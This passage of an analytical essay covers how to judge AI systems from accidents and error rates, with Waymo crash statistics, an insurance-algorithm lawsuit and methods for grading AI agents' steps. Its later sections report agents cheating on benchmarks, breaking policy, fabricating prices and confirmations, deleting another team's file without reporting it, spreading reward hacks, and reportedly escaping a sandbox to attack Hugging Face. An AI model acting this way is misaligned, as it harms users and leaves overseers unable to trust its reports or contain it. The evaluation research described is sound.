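Selection also distorts the picture of how a system fails. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors in a million runs. Ninety involve people in poor light, and 1 in 900 of those errors causes an injury. The other ten involve people lying down, and 1 in 25 of those errors causes an injury. People lying down then account for a tenth of the errors but 80% of the injuries. A reviewer who sees only the injuries would be right to treat this problem as urgent, but wrong to assume it is the detector's most common one. Safeguards look worse than they are for a similar reason. The reviewer sees only the injuries that the supervisor failed to prevent, even if the supervisor caught 99 other misses that week. The calculation that gave an 85% chance of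 overload would therefore not be valid for a case chosen because the safeguard failed.

The other danger is giving a single vivid case too much weight. In the example of the million runs, one injury raised the chance that the system was bad to 22%. Someone who treated that injury as five independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would arrive at 92%. They could easily make this mistake if they read about it in five newspapers or couldn't stop thinking about it. A child's death is more upsetting than a broken wrist, but it is stronger evidence of a bad system only if bad systems are especially likely to cause deaths.

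People also give weight to results that contain no information. In an experiment reported in *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), participants judged other people's effort after seeing exactly how much effort each person had made. The likelihood ratio of a lucky or unlucky result was therefore 1, but luck still affected their judgements. Giving the decision to independent third parties did not remove the bias, and participants who could have avoided learning about the luck did not do so. This is a reason to be cautious about letting reviewers, even those from outside the company, decide informally how much a result should count.

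### The chance of harm before and after the event

Kneer and Machery distinguish two probabilities of an accident. The *ex ante* probability is the one someone could have worked out beforehand from the information available then. The *ex post* probability is the one revised in light of the accident.

For the hospital, the chance of an error on any given run was about 1 in 920 before the first run (10% × 1/100 + 90% × 1/10,000) and about 1 in 110 after the first error. The system hadn't changed, but the error was evidence that its error rate was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

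Anyone deciding whether to repair the system or use it again should use the revised figure, because it draws on everything now known. Negligence, however, is about a decision the hospital made when it had only the 1 in 920 to act on. It would be unfair to blame the hospital for ignoring a figure that nobody could have calculated until the error happened. Kneer and Machery note that both criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by the earlier probability. So even if it is rational to think an accident was more likely because it happened, it doesn't follow that the unlucky person was more negligent. Wittlin cites the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1943 that we think of the duty of care "as though it were imposed before the event".

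The same distinction applies to repairs made after an accident. A developer who adds a second camera may just be acting on the revised figure, so the repair doesn't show that the first design was careless. American federal courts generally don't admit evidence of such repairs to prove negligence.

However, an accident can be evidence of how likely harm was beforehand, or of what the defendant knew. Wittlin discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case about a police officer who shot a driver. The officer said the driver had reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury shouldn't consider this, because the officer couldn't have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters seem right, since an unarmed man has less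 reason to reach into his coat that way. The jury would still have to judge the officer by what he saw, but they could use the fact that the driver was unarmed to work out what that was.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden uses this kind of reasoning to defend hindsight bias. People involved at the time usually had evidence that a short summary leaves out, and what happened is a clue to what that evidence was. Even someone who has all the evidence may be unsure how to interpret it. Hedden imagines a person who can't remember a statistical formula and so can't tell whether a chemical gives people a 99.9% or a 0.1% chance of cancer. If someone exposed to the chemical then gets cancer, the evidence probably supported the higher figure from the start.

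Hedden grants that people can revise their estimates too far. The defence is also weaker for experiments that state the risk, such as the version of the flood story in which an expert put the chance at 5%. It works better for an investigator reading a developer's confusing test results. An accident may help the investigator see what the results implied, but the developer was negligent only if a reasonable engineer would have seen it at the time. Wittlin treats these as separate steps. The outcome has to suggest that the developer misjudged the risk, and the mistake has to be of a kind that suggests carelessness.

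An accident may also draw attention to a precaution that nobody had thought about. Nobes and colleagues suggest this happened in their story about the man who kills someone he takes for a burglar. Readers who learned that the victim was an innocent friend of the family may have realised that the man could have called out first, which would be a sensible reason to think him more negligent. But he could also have called out if the victim had been a burglar, so readers who think of this precaution should judge him equally negligent in both versions.

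The case for inferring negligence from an accident is strongest when the defendant knows more than they are willing to say. Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that if a defendant was in a position to know the risk and now has reason to hide it, a court should raise its estimate of how likely the accident would have seemed to a reasonable person in that position. Many AI developers fit this description, since they have test results that outsiders haven't seen. If a developer hands over complete records of those tests and of the decision to release the system, the court can see what the developer knew and has much less reason to infer it from the injury.

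## Measuring error rates, and what they leave out

In the earlier example of 1,000 operators running the same AI system, luck affected the number of errors much less than the number of injuries. A simple formula gives the size of the difference.

### How much luck is left in a count

If rare events happen independently and we expect n of them, the actual number will typically differ from n by about √n. As a share of the expected number, that is

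relative scatter ≈ √n ÷ n = 1 ÷ √n

Each operator expected 100 errors and half an injury a year. The yearly count typically varies by chance by about 10% of the expected number for errors (1 ÷ √100) and 141% for injuries (1 ÷ √0.5).

Suppose an operator compares that system with one that errs twice as often but is otherwise the same. The worse system averages 200 errors and one injury a year. In any given year, it will almost certainly make more errors than the better system, but it will cause more injuries only about 47% of the time. The two will tie about 35% of the time, usually with no injuries, and the worse system will cause fewer injuries the remaining 18% of the time.

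A regulator who looks at all 1,000 operators together would notice a doubling from the injuries alone, because their total of 500 injuries would vary by chance by only about 4.5%.

Even a large fleet may cause too few disasters to measure their rate reliably. If the whole fleet causes one every 50 years on average, about 90% of five-year periods will pass without one. If an update made disasters ten times as likely, 37% of five-year periods would still pass without one. A regulator who waited for disasters could easily mistake the worse system for the better one, and wouldn't find out until a disaster happened.

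### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A clean record does put a limit on how bad a system is likely to be. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For example, if an AI system reads 1,500 scans without a mistake, the upper limit is 1 in 500. If its error rate were higher than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of reading them all correctly. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,500 scans are too few to show that.

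In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. They started from the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars are no deadlier than this takes 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles without a death, or about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

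The 275 million miles is a minimum. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Being no worse than the average driver is also a modest goal, and Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances needed to answer harder questions, for injuries as well as deaths.

| What the cars have to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Their rate is no higher than that of human drivers (if nothing goes wrong) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
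| Their rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Their rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figures in the middle row reflect how much counts vary by chance. Estimating a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires about 96 events, because 1.96 ÷ √96 is 0.2. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Estimating the injury rate takes far fewer miles because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation.

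### What 271 million driverless miles show

Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the minimum mileage. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. Chance variation in a count of 183 is only about 7%, so luck can't explain a gap this large.

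Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but an independent study found much the same. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and trivial scrapes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes and varies widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

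Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had had none, the upper limit on their death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. If they cut deaths by the same 82% as injury crashes, we should expect about half a death so far, for which the scatter is again 141%. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's analysis covers only city streets.

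The closest figure Waymo gives to a death rate is for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Its cars had about three of these where human drivers would have had 58, a 95% reduction. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves out cases for which it couldn't get a police report. The figure is still strong evidence that the cars have far fewer severe crashes than human drivers, but it is only indirect evidence about deaths, because it doesn't show what share of those crashes would be fatal over a longer distance.

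Waymo also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation helps make up for the shortage of miles driven by driverless cars, but simulations based on human crashes can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would have.

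### Fewer errors, more harm

An error rate counts every error equally, so an evaluator who wants to account for severity has to add up the expected harm from each kind of error.

Suppose two programs check prescriptions. Both sometimes suggest a slightly wrong dose, which injures 1 patient in 100 at an average cost of $1,000. Both also sometimes miss a dangerous combination of drugs, which injures 1 patient in 20 at an average cost of $40,000. The table shows what to expect from a million prescriptions.

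| | Program A: errors | Program A: expected harm | Program B: errors | Program B: expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong dose | 900 | $9,000 | 200 | $2,000 |
| Missed drug combination | 100 | $200,000 | 200 | $400,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | $209,000 | 400 | $402,000 |

Program B makes 60% fewer errors than Program A but does almost twice as much harm, so a hospital that bought it for its lower error rate would be making a bad choice.

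The weights have to be estimated, so luck can still affect the result. If the "1 in 20" comes from five injuries among 100 missed combinations, chance alone would make it vary by about 45%. The hospital can also draw on years of records of human mistakes, because how dangerous a combination is depends mostly on the drugs. Those records help less if the program misses different combinations from the ones doctors miss.

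### Many copies of one model

The formula for scatter assumes that errors are independent, but a thousand cars with the same software may all misread the same new road sign.

If errors come in batches of m, the relative scatter in a count of n errors rises from 1 ÷ √n to √(m ÷ n). A hundred errors in batches of 25 amount to four independent events, so the scatter is 50% instead of 10%. The rule of three also assumes independence. Suppose a person detector misses nobody in 10,000 images. If the images are unrelated, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3 in 10,000. If they all come from 20 video clips, and the detector tends to get a whole clip right or wrong, the test is closer to 20 trials, and the upper limit is about 15%.

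Correlation between errors also affects how much harm people suffer at a given error rate. Two dosing programs might each injure an average of 500 patients a year across a country. One injures one or two people every day, while the other injures nobody for ten years and then, after a faulty update, injures 5,000 in a week. Hospitals could treat one or two extra patients a day but might not cope with 5,000 at once, so some of those patients would probably suffer more than the average harm per injury suggests.

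Correlated errors also weaken safeguards. On the driverless freight train, if two recognisers each missed 4% of obstacles and their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.16%. If the second were a copy of the first and missed half of whatever the first missed, both would miss 2%, more than twelve times as many. Each recogniser's own error rate would be 4% in either case, so an evaluator has to run the two on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

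### Testing in one place and using in another

An error rate also depends on where someone measured it. Waymo's figures show how much difference a place can make, even for human drivers:

| | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |

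The overall 82% is an average that depends on how many miles the cars drove in each city. If Waymo moved its San Francisco cars to Los Angeles, the average would probably fall without any change to the software. Waymo tries to make the comparison fair by weighting the human crash rates towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody has good enough data on when people drive.

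The analysis includes little or no driving in snow, because the cities it covers get hardly any. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven only limited miles so far, so it provides little evidence about how safe they are there.

Software changes are another kind of new condition. Waymo pools crashes from all its releases because each release has too few to analyze separately. Suppose a new release has driven 5 million miles without a serious crash. Those miles alone show only that its rate is probably below 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.21. It would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate is probably no higher than the human rate. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so that might take only weeks, but a developer with a smaller fleet might replace the software before finding out how safe it was. Miles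 from earlier releases are also useful evidence, but only to the extent that the new release behaves like the old ones.

### Whether small errors predict serious harm

Error counts predict harm only if the ratio of errors to harms is fairly stable. Safety engineers have argued about this since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. If the ratio were the same everywhere, a factory could estimate its risk of a major injury by counting its near misses.

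*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates two claims that people have drawn from Heinrich's work. The first is that incidents become rarer as they become more severe, in a triangular ratio. The second is that minor and severe incidents have similar causes. A company that hopes to prevent deaths by preventing near misses needs the second claim to be true. The first isn't enough, because cuts could be more common than fatal falls even if the two had unrelated causes.

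Nobody can check how Heinrich collected or analysed his original data, because only the data printed in his books survive (Manuele, 2011). Newer evidence is mixed. Yorio and Moore used records from more than 25,000 establishments. According to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, a question-and-answer article about the study, they found a triangle when they measured severity by working days lost, but not when they used the American mine safety regulator's severity categories. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there the following year, though with significant caveats. But in American construction, the rate of nonfatal injuries fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off, which could not have happened if the ratio between them were fixed.

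These findings can all be true. A badly run mine may have more accidents of every kind, so its minor incidents help an inspector decide where to look. But preventing minor incidents won't necessarily prevent deaths. In the prescription example, the developer of program A could cut the number of errors by 90% by fixing every slightly wrong dose, but the expected harm would fall by only about 4%.

The ratio can also change when a machine replaces a person. By Waymo's figures, about one in 18 of human drivers' injury crashes is serious or fatal, compared with one in 61 of Waymo's. At the human ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious or fatal, but only three were. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Waymo's cars seem to have a different mix of crashes. Nearly half of their injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about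 a sixth for human drivers.

The human ratio was too pessimistic here, but it could be too optimistic for another system. A developer using small errors as a warning should therefore estimate the ratio from the system itself, check it again after major changes, and keep a separate count of errors that could have killed someone.

### Finding a denominator

All of these calculations require a figure for exposure, because a rise in reported harm may only mean that more people are using AI or reporting its errors. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of this number the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

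Santoro is a little too generous in citing driving as a field that has largely solved the problem because cars record their miles. The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Other companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Most uses of AI don't have an obvious unit to count. For deepfakes, the exposure could be the number of fake files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do harm. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that figure doesn't give the number of hiring decisions, and employers don't have to disclose when AI helped to reject someone.

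Health care has several possible denominators, and the choice makes a big difference. Suppose a hospital links 12 injuries in a year to its AI systems:

| Denominator | Number in a year | Injuries per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of the AI, whether or not anyone sees it | 1,000,000 | 1.2 |
| Every decision in which a doctor responds to the AI | 20,000 | 60 |
| Every patient visit in which an AI is running | 5,000 | 240 |

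The three denominators come from Santoro, and the numbers are invented. A company would prefer to advertise the 1.2. It could halve that rate by making the program check every patient twice as often, but the same 12 people would still be injured. Santoro thinks hospitals could, in principle, count AI-assisted decisions if they recorded when AI had informed a decision. A rate per decision still wouldn't show that the AI caused the injuries. To show that, the hospital would need to compare these patients with similar patients treated without AI.

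Error rates are easier to measure in tests, such as tests of how often an AI agent cheats, because the testers choose how many times to run the system. An organisation that already uses a system can estimate its error rate by having experts check a random sample of decisions. If 30% of 400 sampled decisions are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 25% and 35%, even if the organisation made millions of decisions.

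### The alleged 90% error rate

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group shows what can happen when a percentage is quoted without its denominator. The case concerns nH Predict, a program that predicts how much care elderly patients will need after they leave hospital. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that the company used the program to override doctors and cut off care, knowing that the program had "a 90% error rate".

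The plaintiffs base this figure on their belief that over 90% of denied claims "are reversed" through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the 90% can only refer to denials that someone appealed. Most readers would probably take the figure to mean that nine in ten of the program's decisions are wrong.

On the plaintiffs' figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18%, if all of those denials were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. These figures also leave out the cases in which the insurer paid for the care, so they can't give an error rate for the whole program.

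The 0.2% is itself doubtful. The plaintiffs took it from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, whereas they had Medicare Advantage, which is private insurance for people on Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has better numbers for requests to approve care in advance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7% of these requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those, fully or partly. The same data give three very different percentages:

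| Overturned denials as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed denials | as reported | 80.7% |
| All denials | 11.5% × 80.7% | 9.3% |
| All requests | 7.7% × 11.5% × 80.7% | 0.7% |

These figures cover every Medicare Advantage insurer, whether or not it uses AI, so they are not an estimate for nH Predict. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the largest share of any insurer KFF compared. The share of appeals that succeed ranges from 51% at one insurer to 95.5% at another. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* gives KFF's figure for 2025 as 67%.

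A reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the original denial was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the necessary documents. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company gave up. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, though some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal.

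Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, and Carol Clemens, who could not yet walk unaided, lost every appeal that the complaint describes, despite a 90% success rate for appeals. But people who win their appeals have less reason to sue, so the plaintiffs are a selected sample too.

UnitedHealth denies both the error rate and the reversal figure, which it says appears to come from data for the whole market (UnitedHealth Group, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). The "90% error rate" has been repeated without its denominator. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) correctly calls it an allegation but doesn't mention that it is based on appeals. The paper also reports UnitedHealth's position that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If that is true, the reversals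 measure the errors of the reviewers and the program together.

nH Predict may still be wrong very often, and the injuries the plaintiffs describe are serious whatever its error rate. Better evidence may come out in court. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, a judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over internal records on whether it designed the program to override doctors' judgement. The best way to measure the error rate would be to take a random sample of the program's predictions, including those that led to payment, and ask independent doctors how much care each patient had needed.

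### Judging AI by what it does to people

*Five AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, proposes measuring an AI system's success by its impact on people rather than by mathematical properties such as accuracy or the rate of false alarms. MITRE argues that AI systems are part of a larger whole that influences how people behave and make decisions.

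The insurance case illustrates MITRE's point. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told its staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. Suppose patients with a predicted stay of 20 days did need 20 days on average, but some needed 12 and others 30. If the company used that average as a limit and stopped paying at about 20 days, it would cut off many patients too early, even though an evaluator who checked only the average would find nothing wrong.

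MITRE is right that accuracy matters only because of what it does for people. But past injuries are often a poor measure of a system's effect on people, because a dangerous system may not have hurt anyone yet. Expected harm also measures that effect, but averages out the luck. So someone who accepts MITRE's goal still has reason to count errors, as long as they weight the errors by severity and look at how people use the system. In the insurance example, if a patient loses care too early, the evaluator should count that as an error of the whole process, even if the prediction was good.

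The more harm there is to count, the more an evaluation can rely on it. With 183 injury crashes, Waymo can measure injuries directly instead of estimating them from smaller errors. For deaths, it still has to rely on serious injuries and simulations. A hospital with one new program and no injuries would have to rely almost entirely on errors and on evidence from elsewhere about how dangerous they are.

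## Grading an AI agent's steps as well as its results

Evaluators who count errors rather than injuries must decide what counts as an error. For AI agents, they usually count wrong results. An evaluator gives the agent a task in a test environment, and a program then checks the environment's final state. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems, the program runs tests on the agent's code. In τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, it mostly checks whether the database ends up as it should. The agent passes or fails, and the steps it took usually don't affect the score.

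### A skipped check that makes no difference

Suppose an airline refunds cancelled tickets only if they are insured, and requires its agents to check for insurance first. A careful agent checks, while a careless one refunds anyone who asks. When a customer's ticket is insured, both agents issue the refund and the database ends up the same, so both pass if they are graded only on the result. The careless agent still made an error by skipping the required check, and it passed only because the ticket happened to be insured.

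The careless agent can score well on a whole test by luck. Suppose 95 of the 100 test customers are insured, so it passes 95 times. The careful agent always checks for insurance but makes some unrelated mistake in 5% of cases, so it also passes about 95 times. The airline then gives each agent 10,000 real requests, 30% of them from customers without insurance. The careful agent gets about 500 wrong, while the careless one wrongly pays 3,000 refunds.

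The airline could have discovered this by testing more uninsured customers. A useful check changes the result in at least some runs, so testing results can in principle expose an agent that skips it. But if the check changes the result in only one run in 1,000, an agent that always skips it has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure (0.999^100). Anyone who reads the record of the agent's steps can see the omission in the first run.

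To grade steps, an evaluator keeps a log of everything the agent looked up, changed and told the customer, and compares it with written rules. A simple program can check whether the agent looked up the insurance before paying, but checking whether it described the refund policy correctly is harder and usually takes a person or another AI model. The evaluator can then count a run as a success only if the result is right and the agent broke no rule.

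### How many passing runs broke a rule

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) graded both the steps and the results of three agents from 2025 on τ-bench. An AI grader checked whether each agent followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately and did what it claimed to have done. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered all their questions. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if its result passes but it fails any of these checks.

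| Agent and setting | Right result | Right result and no violation | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral did better than Kimi on the shop tasks when only results counted, but worse when violations counted too. Agents also looked much less reliable when violations counted. GPT-5 got the right result in all four attempts at 58% of the shop tasks, but that share fell to 24% when all four attempts also had to be free of violations.

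"Corrupt" is a strong word for some of these runs, because leaving a customer's question unanswered counts as much as making a forbidden payment. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. But many of the violations were serious. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was breaking the company's policy, and it sometimes promised a customer it would do something and never did. Mistral made up prices, flight details and confirmation numbers. A wrong price can mislead a real customer even if the database is correct, so in such cases the result itself was flawed, in a part the checker didn't cover.

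A few agents also passed by accident. The program playing the customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry it out, and the run counted as a success.

Written rules help less in programming, where there are many acceptable ways to work. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each agent's run with other successful runs at the same task. Its program merges at least five of these runs into a map of approaches known to work. It scores how well a run matches the map and whether the agent worked in a sensible order, for example by testing its code after editing it. Of 1,136 passing runs by eight models, 122 (10.7%) scored so low that Sahoo and colleagues call them "Lucky Passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

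These agents worked badly but did not necessarily break a rule. In 42 of the lucky passes, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked. Another 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests were incomplete, and in 19 the agent made a small change and never tested it. Sahoo and colleagues point out that trial and error is riskier when an agent can't undo its actions.

Cheating is a clearer violation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted hacking exercises. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes were dishonest. For example, models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files.

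Kouremetis contrasts this with an audit of the same benchmark by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs. Kouremetis's percentage is a share of passes, while NIST's is a share of logs. As a share of all runs, Kouremetis's figure is about 15% (41.5 − 26.1), still some 50 times as high as NIST's. The audits covered different models, and NIST warns that its review may have missed some cases.

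### Cheating rates that don't depend on damage

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often different agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

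| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. No real team lost anything, but the tracker still counts it as cheating.

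The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be luck, but smaller differences could be. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, just below Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. The average gives every scenario equal weight, so a company that wants an agent for one kind of work should look at the results for similar environments, which Gray Swan publishes. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

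A cheating rate, like any error rate, doesn't measure expected harm, but cheating on a test can cause harm. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

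### Rewarding the method or the answer

Developers face the same choice when they train a model, because they can reward each good step or only the right answer. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only answers produced about as many right answers as rewarding steps, and needed less human labelling. But to get sound reasoning, the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a grader trained to imitate such feedback. With their best methods, 3.4% of solutions with a right answer contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

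The following year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that grading steps could also improve the answers. They trained one grader on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and another on final answers only, then had each choose the best of many attempts at harder problems. The grader trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the grader trained on final answers.

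Later researchers found ways to label steps without human annotators, and built similar graders for agents that browse the web. Rewarding results has remained popular because it is easier. In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, reported that they had tried rewarding steps but found it hard to define a step or tell whether it was correct. They also found that a model in training learns to exploit the grader.

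Agents also exploit checks on results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. An evaluator who grades steps should therefore probably keep rejected cheats out of the records that other agents can read.

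Psychologists have compared the same two incentives in people. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people tended to make better judgements when they expected to answer for their procedure, but not when they expected to answer only for the outcome. One explanation is that pressure to get a good result gives people no guidance on how to get one, and may just make them anxious.

A much longer experiment found an advantage in judging people by outcomes. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, whose results were published in 2017, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov, Shefali Patil, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Forecasters who were accountable for something were more accurate than those accountable for neither. Those accountable for accuracy did better than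 those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared their knowledge more usefully, which made others more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and they shared knowledge more usefully than those accountable only for accuracy.

These findings are compatible. A forecaster who sees many results over ten months can learn which habits work, including ones that no guideline mentions, and a lucky guess has little effect on the total. People who make a single judgement don't get this chance. An agent that resolves thousands of software problems a day is more like the forecasters, while one that only occasionally takes a dangerous action, such as deleting a company's records, gives its developer few results to learn from. AI agents may not respond to accountability as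 people do, but the argument about how much a result reveals applies to both.

### Rules that agents can satisfy for show

An agent trained to follow a procedure may learn to perform the steps without using the results. The careless airline agent could look up every customer's insurance, ignore what it found and pay the refund anyway. It would still get full marks under a rule that only required the look-up.

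Better grading rules compare steps with one another. Cao and colleagues check what an agent does against the policy, and what it says against the data it retrieved and the actions it took. An agent that reads "not insured" and then pays has broken the policy. But if every customer in the test is insured, an agent that ignores the look-up behaves the same as one that uses it. To tell them apart, the evaluator would have to change the record to "not insured" and see whether the agent still pays.

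Listing every forbidden shortcut in advance is also difficult. When Kouremetis's models received strict instructions with a list of prohibited behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. A general rule may leave fewer gaps than a list. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

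### Penalising a better method

Rules can also be wrong or out of date. If an agent finds a faster and safer way to do a task, an evaluator who insists on the old procedure will penalize the improvement. Of the 122 lucky passes that Sahoo and colleagues found, 15 were valid solutions that took a different approach. Without them, the share of lucky passes would fall from 10.7% to 9.4%. Most of the finding still holds, but a developer who trained agents on these scores would discourage some good work.

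Merging several successful runs reduces the problem, since an agent needn't copy any single one of them, but doesn't solve it completely. A new method won't resemble any earlier run, so testing its result is the better guide. A process score would also be hard to justify if it had nothing to do with good results. Sahoo and colleagues used results to choose the weights in their score, aiming to separate passing runs from failing ones. In new runs, a random passing run would score higher than a random failing one about 77% of the time.

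Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by keeping rules about method to a minimum. For example, "don't delete another team's files without asking" lets an agent choose how to free up space, while "delete the oldest files first" dictates the method. Some required steps, such as getting a customer's consent, matter in themselves, so an agent that skips one hasn't found a better method even if it gets the same result faster.

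### Reading an agent's reasoning

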